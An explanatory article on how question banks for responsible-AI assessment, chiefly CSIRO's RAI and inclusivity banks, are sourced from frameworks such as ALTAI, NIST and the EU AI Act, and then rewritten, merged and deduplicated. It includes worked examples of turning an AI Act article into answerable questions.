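# How question banks for assessing responsible AI are built, cross-checked, versioned and validated

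## What an assessment question bank is

A question bank for responsible AI is a structured set of questions that an assessor puts to the people who build, buy or run an AI system. "Responsible AI" is the usual name in industry and government for the effort to make such systems fair, safe and open to scrutiny. The assessor may be an outside auditor, a risk officer or a member of the project team, and can select the questions that fit the case instead of working through the whole set. By the early 2020s, organisations faced many ethical principles, government questionnaires and draft laws that overlapped heavily and often used different words for the same thing, and several research groups and public bodies began collecting the questions in one place. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has built two large banks. The RAI Question Bank has 245 questions on responsible AI (RAI) in general,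 and the other bank has 253 questions on diversity and inclusion.

### One question and its answer

The questions are mostly plain. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) draws on five existing frameworks, including the European Union's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). ALTAI's section on accountability includes this question: "Did you establish mechanisms that facilitate the AI system's auditability?" The final wording, reproduced in Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020), adds examples, including a traceable development process, a record of where the training data came from, and logs of what the system does and its good and bad effects.

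Suppose the system ranks applicants for public housing. An assessor could ask the head of the housing office, who will know whether the office has a record-keeping policy but probably not what the log files contain. The engineer who maintains the software will know what the log files contain but may know nothing about the policy. Lee and colleagues therefore give each question a level, from 1 for broad questions to executives to 3 for detailed questions to practitioners.

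The possible answers in the RAI Question Bank are yes, no and not applicable, but a yes is of little use without an explanation or evidence. In *Transparency and explainability*, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has officials choose among the same three answers and then explain their choice. Departments that complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* must be ready to produce documents on request. For the auditability question, these would be the logs, data records and development history. The assessor's best test is probably to pick one applicant the office turned down last month and check whether anyone can reconstruct the reason from the records. If nobody can, the right answer is no, even if the written policy looks good.

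Sometimes nobody in the organisation can answer an assessment question. *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, September 2026) reports on a product recommender that a Norwegian marketplace for used goods had bought from a supplier. The marketplace's senior staff could not answer several questions about the recommender's internals. The technical lead explained that the marketplace had built no model of its own and had "bought standard off-the-shelf products". The researchers concluded that many ALTAI questions require a developer's knowledge. Still, the missing answers show an assessor that the organisation depends on a system it cannot inspect.

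ALTAI has a separate question on whether independent third parties can audit the system. The housing office could keep full logs that no outsider can audit, for example because its contract with the supplier forbids outside audits. Auditability and outside audit are therefore two requirements. A requirement here is one thing that a law, standard or guideline calls for, listed separately so that somebody can match a question to it. A source framework is the law, standard, guideline or older questionnaire that a question comes from.

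### Checklists, controls and benchmarks

A checklist is a fixed list that the user goes through in full. The Canadian tool is a checklist, since every question needs an answer for the final score to be accurate. In the *AI Assurance Questionnaire v4.3* from the Home Office, the British interior ministry, the questions a team answers depend on its system. Of the 146 questions, 47 apply to every system, 95 become mandatory for high-risk or business-critical systems, and 4 apply to generative AI. A team with a low-risk tool that doesn't use generative AI therefore answers 47 questions, about a third of the bank, while a team with a high-risk tool answers at least 142.

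A tool's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a checklist or a question bank. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* describes ALTAI as a checklist, yet the web page for the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* invites organisations to pick out the elements relevant to their system and add others as they see fit, which is how people use a question bank. Working through a full list makes it harder to skip an awkward question, but it takes time. After trials of a 2019 draft, the expert group shortened ALTAI partly to reduce the effort of going through every item. Selecting questions takes less effort, but the assessor may select badly.

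A control is a measure that an organisation puts in place to manage a risk, and controls are usually written as instructions. One control in the *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, requires the organisation to establish, document and maintain audit policies and to review them at least once a year. Separate guidance lists what the auditor should check, for instance that the policies deal specifically with AI models and carry version numbers. A control like this is easy to turn into a question ("Do you review your audit policy every year?"), so control lists are a good source of questions for a bank. A bank can also include questions that don't correspond to a neat control, such as one in CSIRO's inclusivity bank about whether designers considered the social and technical consequences of the trade-offs they made.

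A benchmark, unlike a question bank, is a set of tasks that testers run on the model itself, scoring its output. It could show how often a hiring model ranks equally qualified men and women differently, but not who in the company would notice if that gap widened after launch, or whether a rejected applicant has anyone to appeal to. A question bank can cover all of these, but only through what people report and the documents they produce, so a team can answer every question about fairness in good faith and still be wrong about its own system. The two methods work well together because benchmark results are among the better evidence a team can offer for its answers.

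Because a bank works indirectly, it can fail in ways that are hard to see from reading the questions. It may leave out parts of its subject. Coverage is the share of a stated list of requirements or risks that at least one question addresses, while content validity is, more broadly, how well the whole set of questions represents its subject. A bank may also cover everything but measure the wrong thing. If teams with tidy paperwork do well regardless of how their systems treat people, the bank is measuring paperwork. It then lacks construct validity, the degree to which answers or scores measure the quality they are supposed to measure. Finally, two assessors may give different answers about the same system. Inter-rater agreement is how far independent assessors give the same answers, usually after correcting for matches expected by chance.

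### The source frameworks

The RAI Question Bank draws on five frameworks: ALTAI, the Canadian tool, and documents from Microsoft, the state of New South Wales and the US standards agency NIST. ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act appeared after the bank's first version of May 2023, and they matter here mostly for checking the questions against them.

**ALTAI** is a voluntary list of questions grouped under seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy, transparency and accountability. The High-Level Expert Group, a 52-member body the European Commission set up in 2018, published a draft with its ethics guidelines in April 2019, gathered feedback until December and presented the final version in July 2020. The group warned in the draft that complying with the list was not evidence of complying with the law. The web version is still in use; Tokas and colleagues ran their assessments on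 it.

**Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment** is compulsory for federal departments that automate administrative decisions. As of May 2026, it has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The resulting score places a project at one of four impact levels, which determine the safeguards it needs. According to the Government of Canada's instructions, a department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, and it must publish the final result.

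The **NIST AI Risk Management Framework** is voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in January 2023. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. The framework's four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), which compares the framework with ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act, reports that NIST is now revising it. The framework contains outcomes and suggested actions, whereas the Canadian tool has questions. For example, one action in NIST's playbook is to establish whistleblower policies for serious concerns about AI systems, and whoever writes a question bank has to turn that into a question someone can answer.

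Microsoft wrote its Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template for its own product teams and published it in 2022. A separate guide accompanies it. A team describes what its system is for, whom it affects, what could go wrong and what the team will do about it. Teams fill in much of the form with written descriptions, so its prompts are more open-ended than ALTAI's.

The government of New South Wales, Australia, introduced the **NSW AI Assurance Framework** in 2022 as a self-assessment for its own agencies. The questions follow the state's ethics principles for AI, and the project team grades the risks of harm as it works through them.

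**ISO/IEC 42001**, published in December 2023, is the first international standard for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and regular reviews through which an organisation governs its use of AI. It lists 38 controls under nine objectives. Accredited bodies can certify an organisation against it, typically for three years with a yearly check. Dhiman points out that the standard governs an organisation's processes, so certification does not evaluate any particular AI system.

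The **EU AI Act** is binding law and has been in force since August 2024. It bans some practices and puts its heaviest duties, such as risk management, data governance and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, these duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment formally called Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. For high-risk AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the page *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's regulator. So in December 2026, questions about the high-risk duties assess how well an organisation is preparing for them. The Act's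 original bans and its rules for general-purpose models already apply.

These documents overlap a good deal, but a yes under one may not be a yes under the others. The usual way to compare them is a crosswalk, a table that links each question or control to the matching requirements in other frameworks. Dhiman objects that such tables can hide differences in legal status, because an organisation may hold an ISO certificate and still fall short of the Act.

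### An earlier bank, on explainability

The idea of a question bank in AI research predates these assessment tools. In 2020, Q. Vera Liao and colleagues published one for explainable AI, the field that tries to make a system's outputs understandable to its users. *A Question Bank to Assess AI Inclusivity* (Shams, Zowghi and Bano, 2025) describes Liao's bank as representing users' needs for explanation as typical questions. For example, a user might want to know why the system made a certain prediction, and a designer who knows this can plan for it. Other researchers later tried the bank with art historians using an AI image-search system and proposed 11 new questions.

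Liao's bank contains questions that users have about a system, for designers to collect and address. Unlike an assessor, a designer can use them without judging anyone's conduct. The assessment banks kept the format, a stored set of questions to pick from, but changed who has to answer.

### The two CSIRO banks

The RAI Question Bank began as QB4AIRA, which Lee, Perera and colleagues presented in their paper *QB4AIRA* in May 2023. The team works at Data61, CSIRO's digital research arm, and argued that nobody had properly combined the risk questions scattered across existing frameworks. The first version had 293 questions, which the team sorted under Australia's national AI ethics principles. The team described the bank under its present name in August 2024, and the January 2025 version has 245 questions. In May 2025, the magazine IEEE Software published Lee, Perera and colleagues' article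 on the first version, also titled *QB4AIRA*. The web page for CSIRO's *Question Bank for Safe and Responsible AI Risk Assessment* lists the papers and has an interactive version that users can filter by phase of the system's life, risk category or evaluation method.

The inclusivity question bank has a narrower purpose, which is to assess how far an AI project includes people of different backgrounds and abilities, both among those who make the system and among those it affects. Shams, Zowghi and Bano, then all at Data61, found no existing tool for this and released their own in June 2025. Its 253 questions fall into five groups, which they call pillars: 57 on humans, 53 on data, 92 on process, 23 on the system and 28 on governance. One of the system questions is "Does the model specification include how and what sources of bias were identified?" An assessor can answer this by reading the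 specification, but other questions, such as whether the system respects human rights and individual autonomy, need far more judgement.

The team wrote some of the questions themselves and generated others with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. They took 15 from the RAI Question Bank, so the two banks are not fully independent. They tried out the new bank on 70 simulated personas, invented respondents whose answers GPT-4o wrote. The journal AI and Ethics has accepted a paper on the bank, and in February 2026 the team put a sample of 25 questions, about a tenth of the total, online as CSIRO's *A Question Bank to Assess Inclusive AI* (2026). Outsiders have to ask the team for the full bank, which makes it harder to check than ALTAI or the Canadian tool, whose questions are public.

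## Choosing the guidelines, frameworks and studies to draw on

A question bank mostly repeats concerns found in its sources, so the choice of sources determines much of its content. For CSIRO's RAI Question Bank, researchers searched for existing assessment frameworks and ended up with five. For CSIRO's inclusivity question bank, they instead relied mainly on a set of guidelines and a literature review that team members had helped to write.

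### The search behind the RAI Question Bank

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) describe their November 2022 search in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*. They searched the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore, ScienceDirect, SpringerLink and Google Scholar for academic papers, and used ordinary Google search for grey literature, meaning government forms, company templates and other documents from outside academic publishing. Each search combined three groups of terms: artificial intelligence and machine learning, with their abbreviations; "risk" and "impact"; and forms of assess, evaluate, measure, mitigate and manage. The terms were all in English and did not include "audit".

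The team then followed references in both directions, a method called snowballing. They went backward by reading documents' reference lists for earlier work, and forward by looking up later work that cited those documents. Snowballing can catch documents with unusual vocabulary, but only if a citation connects them to something the team has already found.

Lee and colleagues report that this stage brought in 63 documents. They scored academic papers against four quality criteria and grey literature against six, giving 1 for yes, 0.5 for partly and 0 for no. Papers needed at least 2 points and grey literature at least 3. Both cut-offs are half the maximum, so a document that partly met every criterion would just have passed. Xia and colleagues cared most about concreteness, meaning how far a document gave a method of assessment and not just principles. One of them scored it and two others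 reviewed the scores, but they concede that people can disagree about what counts as concrete.

Sixteen documents remained after selection, all of them grey literature. The two accounts differ slightly on why no academic papers were included. Lee and colleagues describe a points threshold for papers. Xia and colleagues write that they left papers out because they wanted frameworks already in use, and because the papers either discussed those same frameworks or gave too little detail. Either way, the bank did not draw directly on research into how AI systems fail.

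| Published in or by | Frameworks kept | Chosen for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | NIST, Microsoft |
| European Union bodies | 2 | ALTAI |
| United Kingdom | 2 | none |
| Netherlands | 2 | none |
| Germany | 1 | none |
| Canada | 1 | Algorithmic Impact Assessment |
| Australia | 1 | New South Wales |
| Singapore | 1 | none |
| World Economic Forum | 1 | none |

Sixteen is a fairly small number of frameworks. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024) cites a review by Stahl and colleagues that had counted 38 impact assessment methods by 2021. The requirement for concrete methods in practical use probably explains some of the difference. Xia and colleagues also acknowledge that their 16 may not cover every existing framework, since companies keep some private.

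### What the sixteen frameworks lacked

Eleven of the 16 named the ethical principles behind them. All eleven dealt with human wellbeing and ten with fairness, but only five dealt with contestability, people's ability to challenge decisions about them.

There were practical gaps too. All 16 had questions for development teams, but only the Dutch government's framework on fundamental rights specified who should answer at each stage. Three covered the people who buy AI systems. Only the British data protection regulator's toolkit sorted its questions by stage of the system's life, and only ALTAI changed later questions based on earlier answers. None specified what data, tools or money each step would require.

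Xia and colleagues also looked for questions about mitigation risk, which is the risk that remains after a fix or that the fix itself creates. For example, a housing office might remove postcodes from its applicant ranking to reduce bias, then find that the ranking has become less accurate for rural applicants. Only two frameworks, from New South Wales and the Dutch organisation ECP, covered this, both briefly. The New South Wales question was "Are there any residual risks?"

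The researchers ended by announcing a question bank that would label each question by principle, stakeholder and stage, and this became the RAI Question Bank. Labels can fix the poor organization of existing questions, but a bank that merges frameworks will still lack any question they all omit unless its developers write it themselves.

### From sixteen to five

Lee and colleagues chose five frameworks for their global recognition, inclusion of risk assessment questions, and representation of different regions and industry leaders. They give no measure of recognition and no rule for when these criteria conflict.

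The grounds for selection do conflict. Xia and colleagues class three of the 16 frameworks, including NIST's and Singapore's, as "descriptive", meaning that they offer general guidance without a detailed procedure. The bank draws on NIST's framework, which lacks ready-made questions, but not on Singapore's, which already had a set to accompany it. Singapore's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, by its data protection regulator, PDPC, refers readers to a self-assessment guide, the World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020). Its questions include whether the organisation's board or senior management takes part in governing its AI, and whether staff have the training to interpret a model's output and detect bias in data. With the guide included, Singapore's framework meets the second ground better than NIST's does, and it would have been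 the bank's only Asian source. NIST's was probably chosen because it is better known.

New South Wales is an odd choice for a different reason. Its framework was eight months old at the time of the search and applied only to one Australian state's agencies, so it can hardly have qualified through global recognition. It was presumably included to represent its region, and it suited an Australian team that sorts its questions under Australia's ethics principles. CSIRO has since helped the state government develop a successor, the AI Assessment Framework, so a future version of the bank that used it would draw partly on CSIRO's own advice.

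Six of the 16 frameworks came from non-governmental bodies, and none of these made the final five. Leaving out two of them, the World Economic Forum's toolkit on AI for children and an assessment tool for public authorities from the German group AlgorithmWatch, looks like a real loss. Both arrange their questions by ethical principle, and both were among the five of the 16 that covered contestability. The finished RAI Question Bank has 4 questions on contestability and 57 on accountability. The two tools might not have evened this out, but they were the obvious places to look for more questions on contestability.

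The choice of sources also affects which subjects look important. In the bank's first version, Lee and colleagues counted how many of the five frameworks shared each theme and suggested that widely shared themes deserve more attention. But the frameworks' writers did not reach their views independently, as this reasoning requires. They meet and read one another's work. The PDPC, for example, acknowledges feedback from taking part in the European expert group that wrote ALTAI. A theme that appears in all five sources may simply have spread easily among governments and large companies, while a problem familiar mainly to welfare claimants could appear in one source or none.

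### The sources of the inclusivity question bank

The guidelines behind the inclusivity bank come from Zowghi and da Rimini's *Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Shams and colleagues count 46 guidelines, but the 2023 text has 47 numbered items. The guidelines draw mainly on two 2022 reports, the World Economic Forum's on equity and inclusion in AI and NIST's on bias. Zowghi and da Rimini also used literature reviews, conversations with specialists, and feedback from an industry organisation and a think tank at Australia's National Artificial Intelligence Centre. They do not claim that the guidelines are complete.

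Many of the guidelines are specific. One recommends watching for changes in the setting where people use a system, because a medical system trained in large city hospitals may work badly in small rural ones. Zowghi and da Rimini deliberately left out fairness, transparency and explainability as subjects in their own right. They also treated bias as mostly out of scope, because plenty of detailed guidance on it already existed.

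For the literature review, *Challenges and Solutions in AI for All*, Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2023) searched the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore, ScienceDirect and Scopus for peer-reviewed papers in English from 2017 to 2022 on diversity or inclusion in AI. The main search produced 184 papers after they removed duplicates, and they kept 14 of these after closer reading. They found another 237 candidates in reference lists and the proceedings of two conferences, and kept 26. A pilot search had already found eight more, bringing the total to 48.

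They extracted 55 challenges in making AI inclusive from these papers. One is the shortage of images of dark skin in the data used to train systems that diagnose skin conditions. They also listed 24 challenges in using AI to promote inclusion, for instance in hiring. More than 40 of the 55 challenges are each supported by only one paper. The team rated five of the 48 papers as poor in quality but kept them. This is defensible for a question bank, because a weak paper can still point to a real problem and an unnecessary question takes an assessor only a few minutes. However, a challenge's inclusion in the list is weak evidence of how common or serious it is.

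The search terms had a larger effect. When the team added "bias" or "fairness" to a trial search, the number of results in the ACM library rose from 92 to more than 669,000, too many to read, so they dropped both words. But a study of speech recognition that fails for speakers with certain accents may well describe the problem as bias, and the search would have missed it unless the study also mentioned diversity or inclusion. Shams and colleagues therefore overstated the review's coverage when they later described it as an analysis of "all the relevant academic articles".

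The guidelines and the review are also not independent of each other. Zowghi and da Rimini used the team's own review when they wrote the guidelines, and some advice appears in both in nearly the same words, such as the recommendation to work out what purpose gender serves before building it into a facial analysis service. Agreement between the two sources on a point like this adds little, since both may be repeating the same paper.

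### What each kind of source supplies

Question writers get different kinds of material from guidelines, studies, laws and incident records, as police face recognition illustrates. Zowghi and da Rimini recommend that organisations adopt policies on how they collect and use biometric data and images of faces. A question writer can turn this advice into a question about whether an organisation has such a policy.

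Studies show assessors what can go wrong. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes three academic audits in India of commercial face and speech services. Services that performed well on Western benchmarks did much worse on Indian faces and voices. An assessor who knows this and is reviewing a police face recognition system will want to see accuracy figures for the population the police will scan.

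Laws establish what an organisation owes to others. In Buenos Aires, the law allowed the police system to search only for people on a list of fugitives. Court-ordered examinations in 2022 found that users had run queries on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, and the case ended with a ruling that the system was unconstitutional. Without this record, someone working only from the guideline, or even from the law, might never think to ask whether the software stops an officer from searching for a person who isn't on the list.

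Lee and colleagues later also drew on one law and one standard. Neither CSIRO team lists incident records among its sources, although both mention them. Xia and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database held more than 2,200 reports by January 2023. Shams and colleagues cite a study of incident databases in which nearly half of the incidents involved discrimination by race, gender or age. Incident records are also biased, because they contain only what somebody noticed and reported, but they are the best available protection against a bank that covers only the problems experts expected.

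### Who is missing from the sources

None of the 16 frameworks came from Africa or Latin America. In the literature review, 29 of the 48 first authors worked in the United States, three in the United Kingdom, and none in Africa or Latin America. Gender was a subject of 23 papers, race of 15, disability of four, and neurodiversity and language of one each. The guidelines partly make up for this, since one deals with data sovereignty and draws on Indigenous researchers' arguments for community control over data about their own people.

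*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) criticises risk assessment in general for relying on experts from the Global North, and suggests analysing news coverage as a further source. News reports could reveal harms that no framework mentions, but they would also reflect editors' preferences for dramatic stories.

A wider search would have helped only a little, because there was not much to find. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years. They work in this field and want funders to pay for more audits, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but they name the cases they found. Some of their own work is unpublished, including an audit of a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children for risk of harm. They found that in practice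 the system detected poverty and often scored children unlike any in its training data.

More material exists now than in 2022. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN, 2024) has published a guide to AI governance that includes a risk assessment template. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, examined 135 countries and found that national frameworks in the Global South cover substantially more ground than they did in the index's first edition. Most of these frameworks are still voluntary. Where a framework covered a policy area, it was binding in 22% of cases in the Global South and 58% in the Global North. A team that updates its question bank by adding laws will therefore tilt it further towards the North, even though many of the newer Southern sources are guidelines it could use just as easily.

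### A risk tool from India

INDIAai's *Risk Identification and Assessment Tool* is an example of what a source from outside this group might add. The tool is on an Indian government website but comes from industry. In *Industry body Nasscom launches responsible AI hub and resource kit*, Gupta lists Microsoft, Deloitte, IBM Research and two Indian companies among the partners. Microsoft was therefore involved in both this kit and one of the RAI Question Bank's five sources.

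The tool should not be rejected just because its 43 risks are written as statements, although a strict reading of the requirement that a source already contain questions would exclude it. "Customers unable to opt-in and opt-out from sharing their private information" is easy to turn into a question, certainly easier than many of NIST's outcomes. The list also includes practical risks, such as network failures that delay decisions and the loss of in-house knowledge that staff would need to step in when a model goes wrong.

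The tool's weakness is that its impact ratings leave out harm to the people the system makes decisions about. Users rate a risk's impact on seven measures, including revenue, gross margin, growth and brand, and the tool uses the highest rating. If a lender's model wrongly turned away thousands of poor applicants, the risk would rate as serious only if it also threatened the lender's income, reputation, security or legal position. Only three of the 43 risks are listed under "Societal", and the first of those is the loss of consumer trust.

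The list also doesn't mention caste, religion or language. For questions about caste, LibTech India's work, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe, would be a better source. Its researchers analysed tens of millions of wage payments under India's rural employment scheme and broke down the delays and rejections by caste. Adding the Indian tool to the RAI Question Bank would have added another country to the bank's sources, but it would not have represented the people whose wages arrived late.

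## Turning source texts into questions

Source frameworks contain questions, instructions, desired outcomes, risk ratings and articles of law, which the developers of a question bank must convert to the same form. They first extract whatever could become a question, then rewrite the extracts as answerable questions and merge those that cover the same point. These steps take more judgement than a reader of the finished list would expect.

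### Extracting questions from the sources

Lee and colleagues condensed 382 questions from the five frameworks behind the RAI Question Bank into 293. Each original question has an internal ID, which lets the team track its source framework, and each finished question has a global ID for outside users. Keeping both IDs is useful because anyone who finds a question odd can go back to the source and check the original wording.

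Extracting questions from ALTAI and the Canadian tool was mostly copying, but turning NIST's outcomes into questions took more work. Where a framework had only broad text on a subject, Lee and colleagues inferred more detailed questions from it. This is sensible, since an engineer can't do much with a broad statement, but a user may take the source label on a question to mean that NIST recommends that particular detail, when the label only shows where the idea came from.

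Even light rewriting can change a question's meaning. ALTAI's question on auditability begins "Did you establish mechanisms", which is about what the team did for one system. In the RAI bank's first version, it begins "Do you establish mechanisms", which sounds like a question about what the team usually does. An engineer who normally sets up logs but skipped them for the housing office's ranking system should answer no to ALTAI's wording but might well answer yes to the bank's.

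Some questions in the bank's first version kept the risk-grading format of the New South Wales framework. For example, one that begins "What is the extent of the risk associated with incomplete documentation" can't be answered with yes or no. The obvious fix is to ask whether the documents exist and grade the risk later.

The inclusivity bank started from advice, so its developers had to write every question. For the first version, Shams and colleagues wrote 128 questions by hand from the guidelines by Zowghi and da Rimini. They report typically writing 4 to 10 questions per guideline, but four for each of the 46 guidelines would make 184. The average is 2.8, and at least 14 guidelines must have had fewer than four. The published sample is too small to show which ones.

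### Rules for a good question

Survey researchers have studied bad questions for decades and have checklists for finding them. One of the most widely used is the Question Appraisal System (QAS-99), from the Research Triangle Institute in the United States. *Survey question evaluation at scale* (Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 27 yes-or-no decisions in eight steps. The reviewer checks, among other things, whether the wording is clear, what the question assumes the respondent knows, how much the respondent must remember or calculate, and whether the answer categories fit. In an earlier comparison that the paper cites, reviewers using the system found more problems than informal expert review or interviews with test respondents did.

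The 27 decisions don't matter equally. Vague wording and "double-barrelled" questions, which ask two things at once, are among the faults with well-established links to measurement error. When three evaluators applied an extended version of the system to ten questions, they mostly agreed on whether a question had a problem but much less on what the problem was. The rules catch many faults, but this disagreement means a question writer can't apply them mechanically.

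The most useful rule is to ask about one thing at a time. If the housing office has trained its staff but gives them no time to check the rankings, "Are staff trained and resourced?" has no correct answer. One manager may say yes because of the training and another no because of the lack of time, and an assessor reading the form later can't tell what either meant.

The person who gets the question must also be able to answer it. Simpler wording wouldn't have helped the Norwegian marketplace answer questions about its supplier's recommender, so the writer has to decide whether the question is for the buyer or the supplier. A buyer can at least say whether the contract entitles it to the supplier's test results.

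Leading wording is harder to avoid in an assessment than in most surveys, because respondents know that a responsible organisation is supposed to say yes. The RAI bank's first version includes the question "Do you ensure that the AI system can be audited independently?" Few managers would want to be on record saying no. Survey researchers call this tendency to give the respectable answer social desirability bias. Asking about an event, as in "Has anyone from outside the company audited this system in the past twelve months?", reduces the bias because a manager who falsely answers yes has to invent an audit.

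The question should state its unit, meaning the system, project or organisation it is about. One question in the inclusivity bank is about whether people can opt out of data collection "in your AI projects". If an organisation has five projects and offers an opt-out in three, both yes and no are misleading. Changing the wording to "in this project" would fix this, but the organisation would have to answer the question five times.

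The writer of a question should name the evidence that would settle it. An assessor wants to know whether the answer is true, whereas an opinion survey treats the answer itself as the data. If no document, test or interview could show that a yes was false, the writer should rewrite or delete the question. Shams and colleagues deleted one that began "Do you believe in the importance of establishing an inclusive AI ecosystem". Even a sincere yes would reveal almost nothing about the organisation's AI.

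### From an article of law to five questions

Suppose that the housing office is in the European Union and that its ranking system counts as high-risk. From December 2027, Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require the office to assign human oversight of the system to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support. A hurried writer might turn this into:

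*Do you ensure that competent, trained and well-supported staff have effective oversight of your AI systems?*

The draft breaks nearly every rule. It is leading, combines several matters and covers all the office's systems at once. The writer has also added the word "effective", and nobody could say what evidence would prove it. The draft leaves out "authority", which may be the most important word in the article, because a clerk who recognises a bad ranking but isn't allowed to change it isn't overseeing the system.

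To fix this, the writer first lists the article's separate requirements. They then write a question for each one and decide who can answer it and what would count as proof.

| Required by the article | Question | Who can answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Has the office named the people who oversee this ranking system? | Head of the office | Job descriptions or a written appointment |
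| Competence | Can each of them explain what a ranking does and doesn't take into account? | The overseers | A short interview about a real case |
| Training | Has each of them completed training on this system? | Their manager | Training records and course material |
| Authority | Can they set aside a ranking they think is wrong? | The overseers | The written rule, and a case in which someone did so |
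| Support | Do they have working hours set aside for checking rankings? | The overseers | Rosters and the number of cases per person |

These questions are easier to apply than the article, partly because the question writer has made choices that the law leaves open. The article doesn't define "necessary" support, and working hours are only one kind. An office that sets no hours aside but gives its overseers very few cases might still comply. The bank should therefore make clear to assessors that a "no" in the last row is a reason to look further, not proof of a breach.

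The office could also answer yes to all five questions while its overseers approve every ranking they see. A good writer would probably also ask how many rankings the overseers changed last year. This question goes beyond the article's wording, like the questions Lee and colleagues inferred from broad text, so the writer needs to label it as their own addition.

One sentence of law has now become five or six questions, which helps explain how banks reach 250 questions. Keeping only the broad draft would shorten the bank, but the assessor would have to work out the missing questions during the interview.

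### Two faulty questions from the RAI bank

The first version of the RAI Question Bank has a question, labelled as NIST's, that begins "Do you explain, validate, and document the AI model and the output data" and goes on to mention interpretation in context, responsible use and governance. The quoted part alone contains six questions, because it applies three verbs to two objects. A team that has documented its model but never validated it can't accurately answer yes or no.

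Rewriting the source text as a question caused part of the problem. In NIST's framework, the organisation explains, validates and documents the model, and separately interprets the system's output in its context. In the bank's question, "interpreted" only describes the data, so the question no longer covers the work of interpreting the output.

For the housing office, a repair could start with a question about validation: "Has anyone compared this system's rankings with caseworkers' decisions about the same applicants?" The engineer should know and can produce the comparison. Documentation needs its own question, perhaps "Is there a written description of the data this model uses and its known weaknesses?" To find out whether staff interpret the output correctly, the assessor should ask the staff, because asking three caseworkers what a high ranking means will probably be more informative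 than asking their manager whether the caseworkers understand it.

Another entry in the same version contains two questions. The first, "How do you decide on such trade-offs?", doesn't fit a yes-or-no format. The second is whether the team ensures that it documents the decision. The word "such" also refers to the previous question, which is fine on a checklist that people go through in order, but an assessor who picks the entry out of a bank has to guess which trade-offs it means. Lee and colleagues later revised their wording after feedback from users, so newer versions may have fewer of these faults.

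### Merging duplicates by hand

The RAI team condensed 382 questions into 293, a reduction of 89, or 23%. If the team only combined questions, without dropping or splitting any, at least 204 of the originals were not matched with any other question from the five frameworks. That is surprisingly many for documents that overlap so much. Perhaps the frameworks share subjects more than details, or the team was cautious about merging.

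The first version includes two overlapping questions from ALTAI, which may reflect caution or oversight. The one under accountability is about mechanisms for auditability, with traceability and logging as examples. The one under transparency is "Do you establish measures that can ensure traceability?" A team with good logs would answer both with the same logs.

Duplicate questions are easy to miss. A set of 382 questions contains 72,771 possible pairs, too many to check one by one. People who merge questions by hand usually sort them by topic and compare them only within each topic, so two versions of a question can survive if they are sorted into different topics.

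For the third version of the inclusivity bank, Shams and colleagues combined their 128 hand-written questions with 230 from GPT-4o, then cut the 358 to 264. The first author did the merging and the others reviewed it. After an update to the guidelines that left the total unchanged, two team members went through the list again for the fifth version. They removed opinion questions and duplicates that the first merge and review had missed, and rephrased other questions for clarity, leaving 223. The team doesn't report how many of the 41 deleted questions were duplicates, or what rule it used to decide that two questions were the same.

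A simple rule would be to look for a system that would get different answers to the two questions. If there is one, merging them would lose a requirement. For example, the RAI bank's first version includes the question "Can the AI system produce outcomes that all users can understand?" and another on whether the team assesses how far people can understand the system's decisions. A team that had tested its system and found that users could not understand its outcomes would answer no to the first and yes to the second. Similarly, the Canadian question is about whether a system can produce reasons for its decisions, while ALTAI's is about telling users those reasons. The housing office's software might record a reason for every ranking but never show it to applicants.

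### Finding duplicates with software

Software can search all 72,771 pairs in moments. It turns each question into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and compares the directions of the vectors. For two questions with vectors *a* and *b*, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖) = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²)

In the simplest version, each number in the vector is the count of one word. The result is then 0 for two questions that share no words and 1 for two that use the same words in the same proportions.

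A program that merges questions with similar wording can combine different questions and miss duplicates. "Do you keep logs of the system's decisions?" and "Do you audit logs of the system's decisions?" each contain eight distinct words and share seven, so their cosine similarity is 7 / (√8 × √8), or about 0.88. A program that merged every pair above 0.8 would combine them, even though many organisations keep logs that nobody reads. It would leave "Can a rejected applicant appeal?" and "Is there a way for people to challenge refusals?" separate, although they mean practically the same thing. Those questions have five and nine words and share only "a", so their similarity is 1 / (√5 × √9), or about 0.15.

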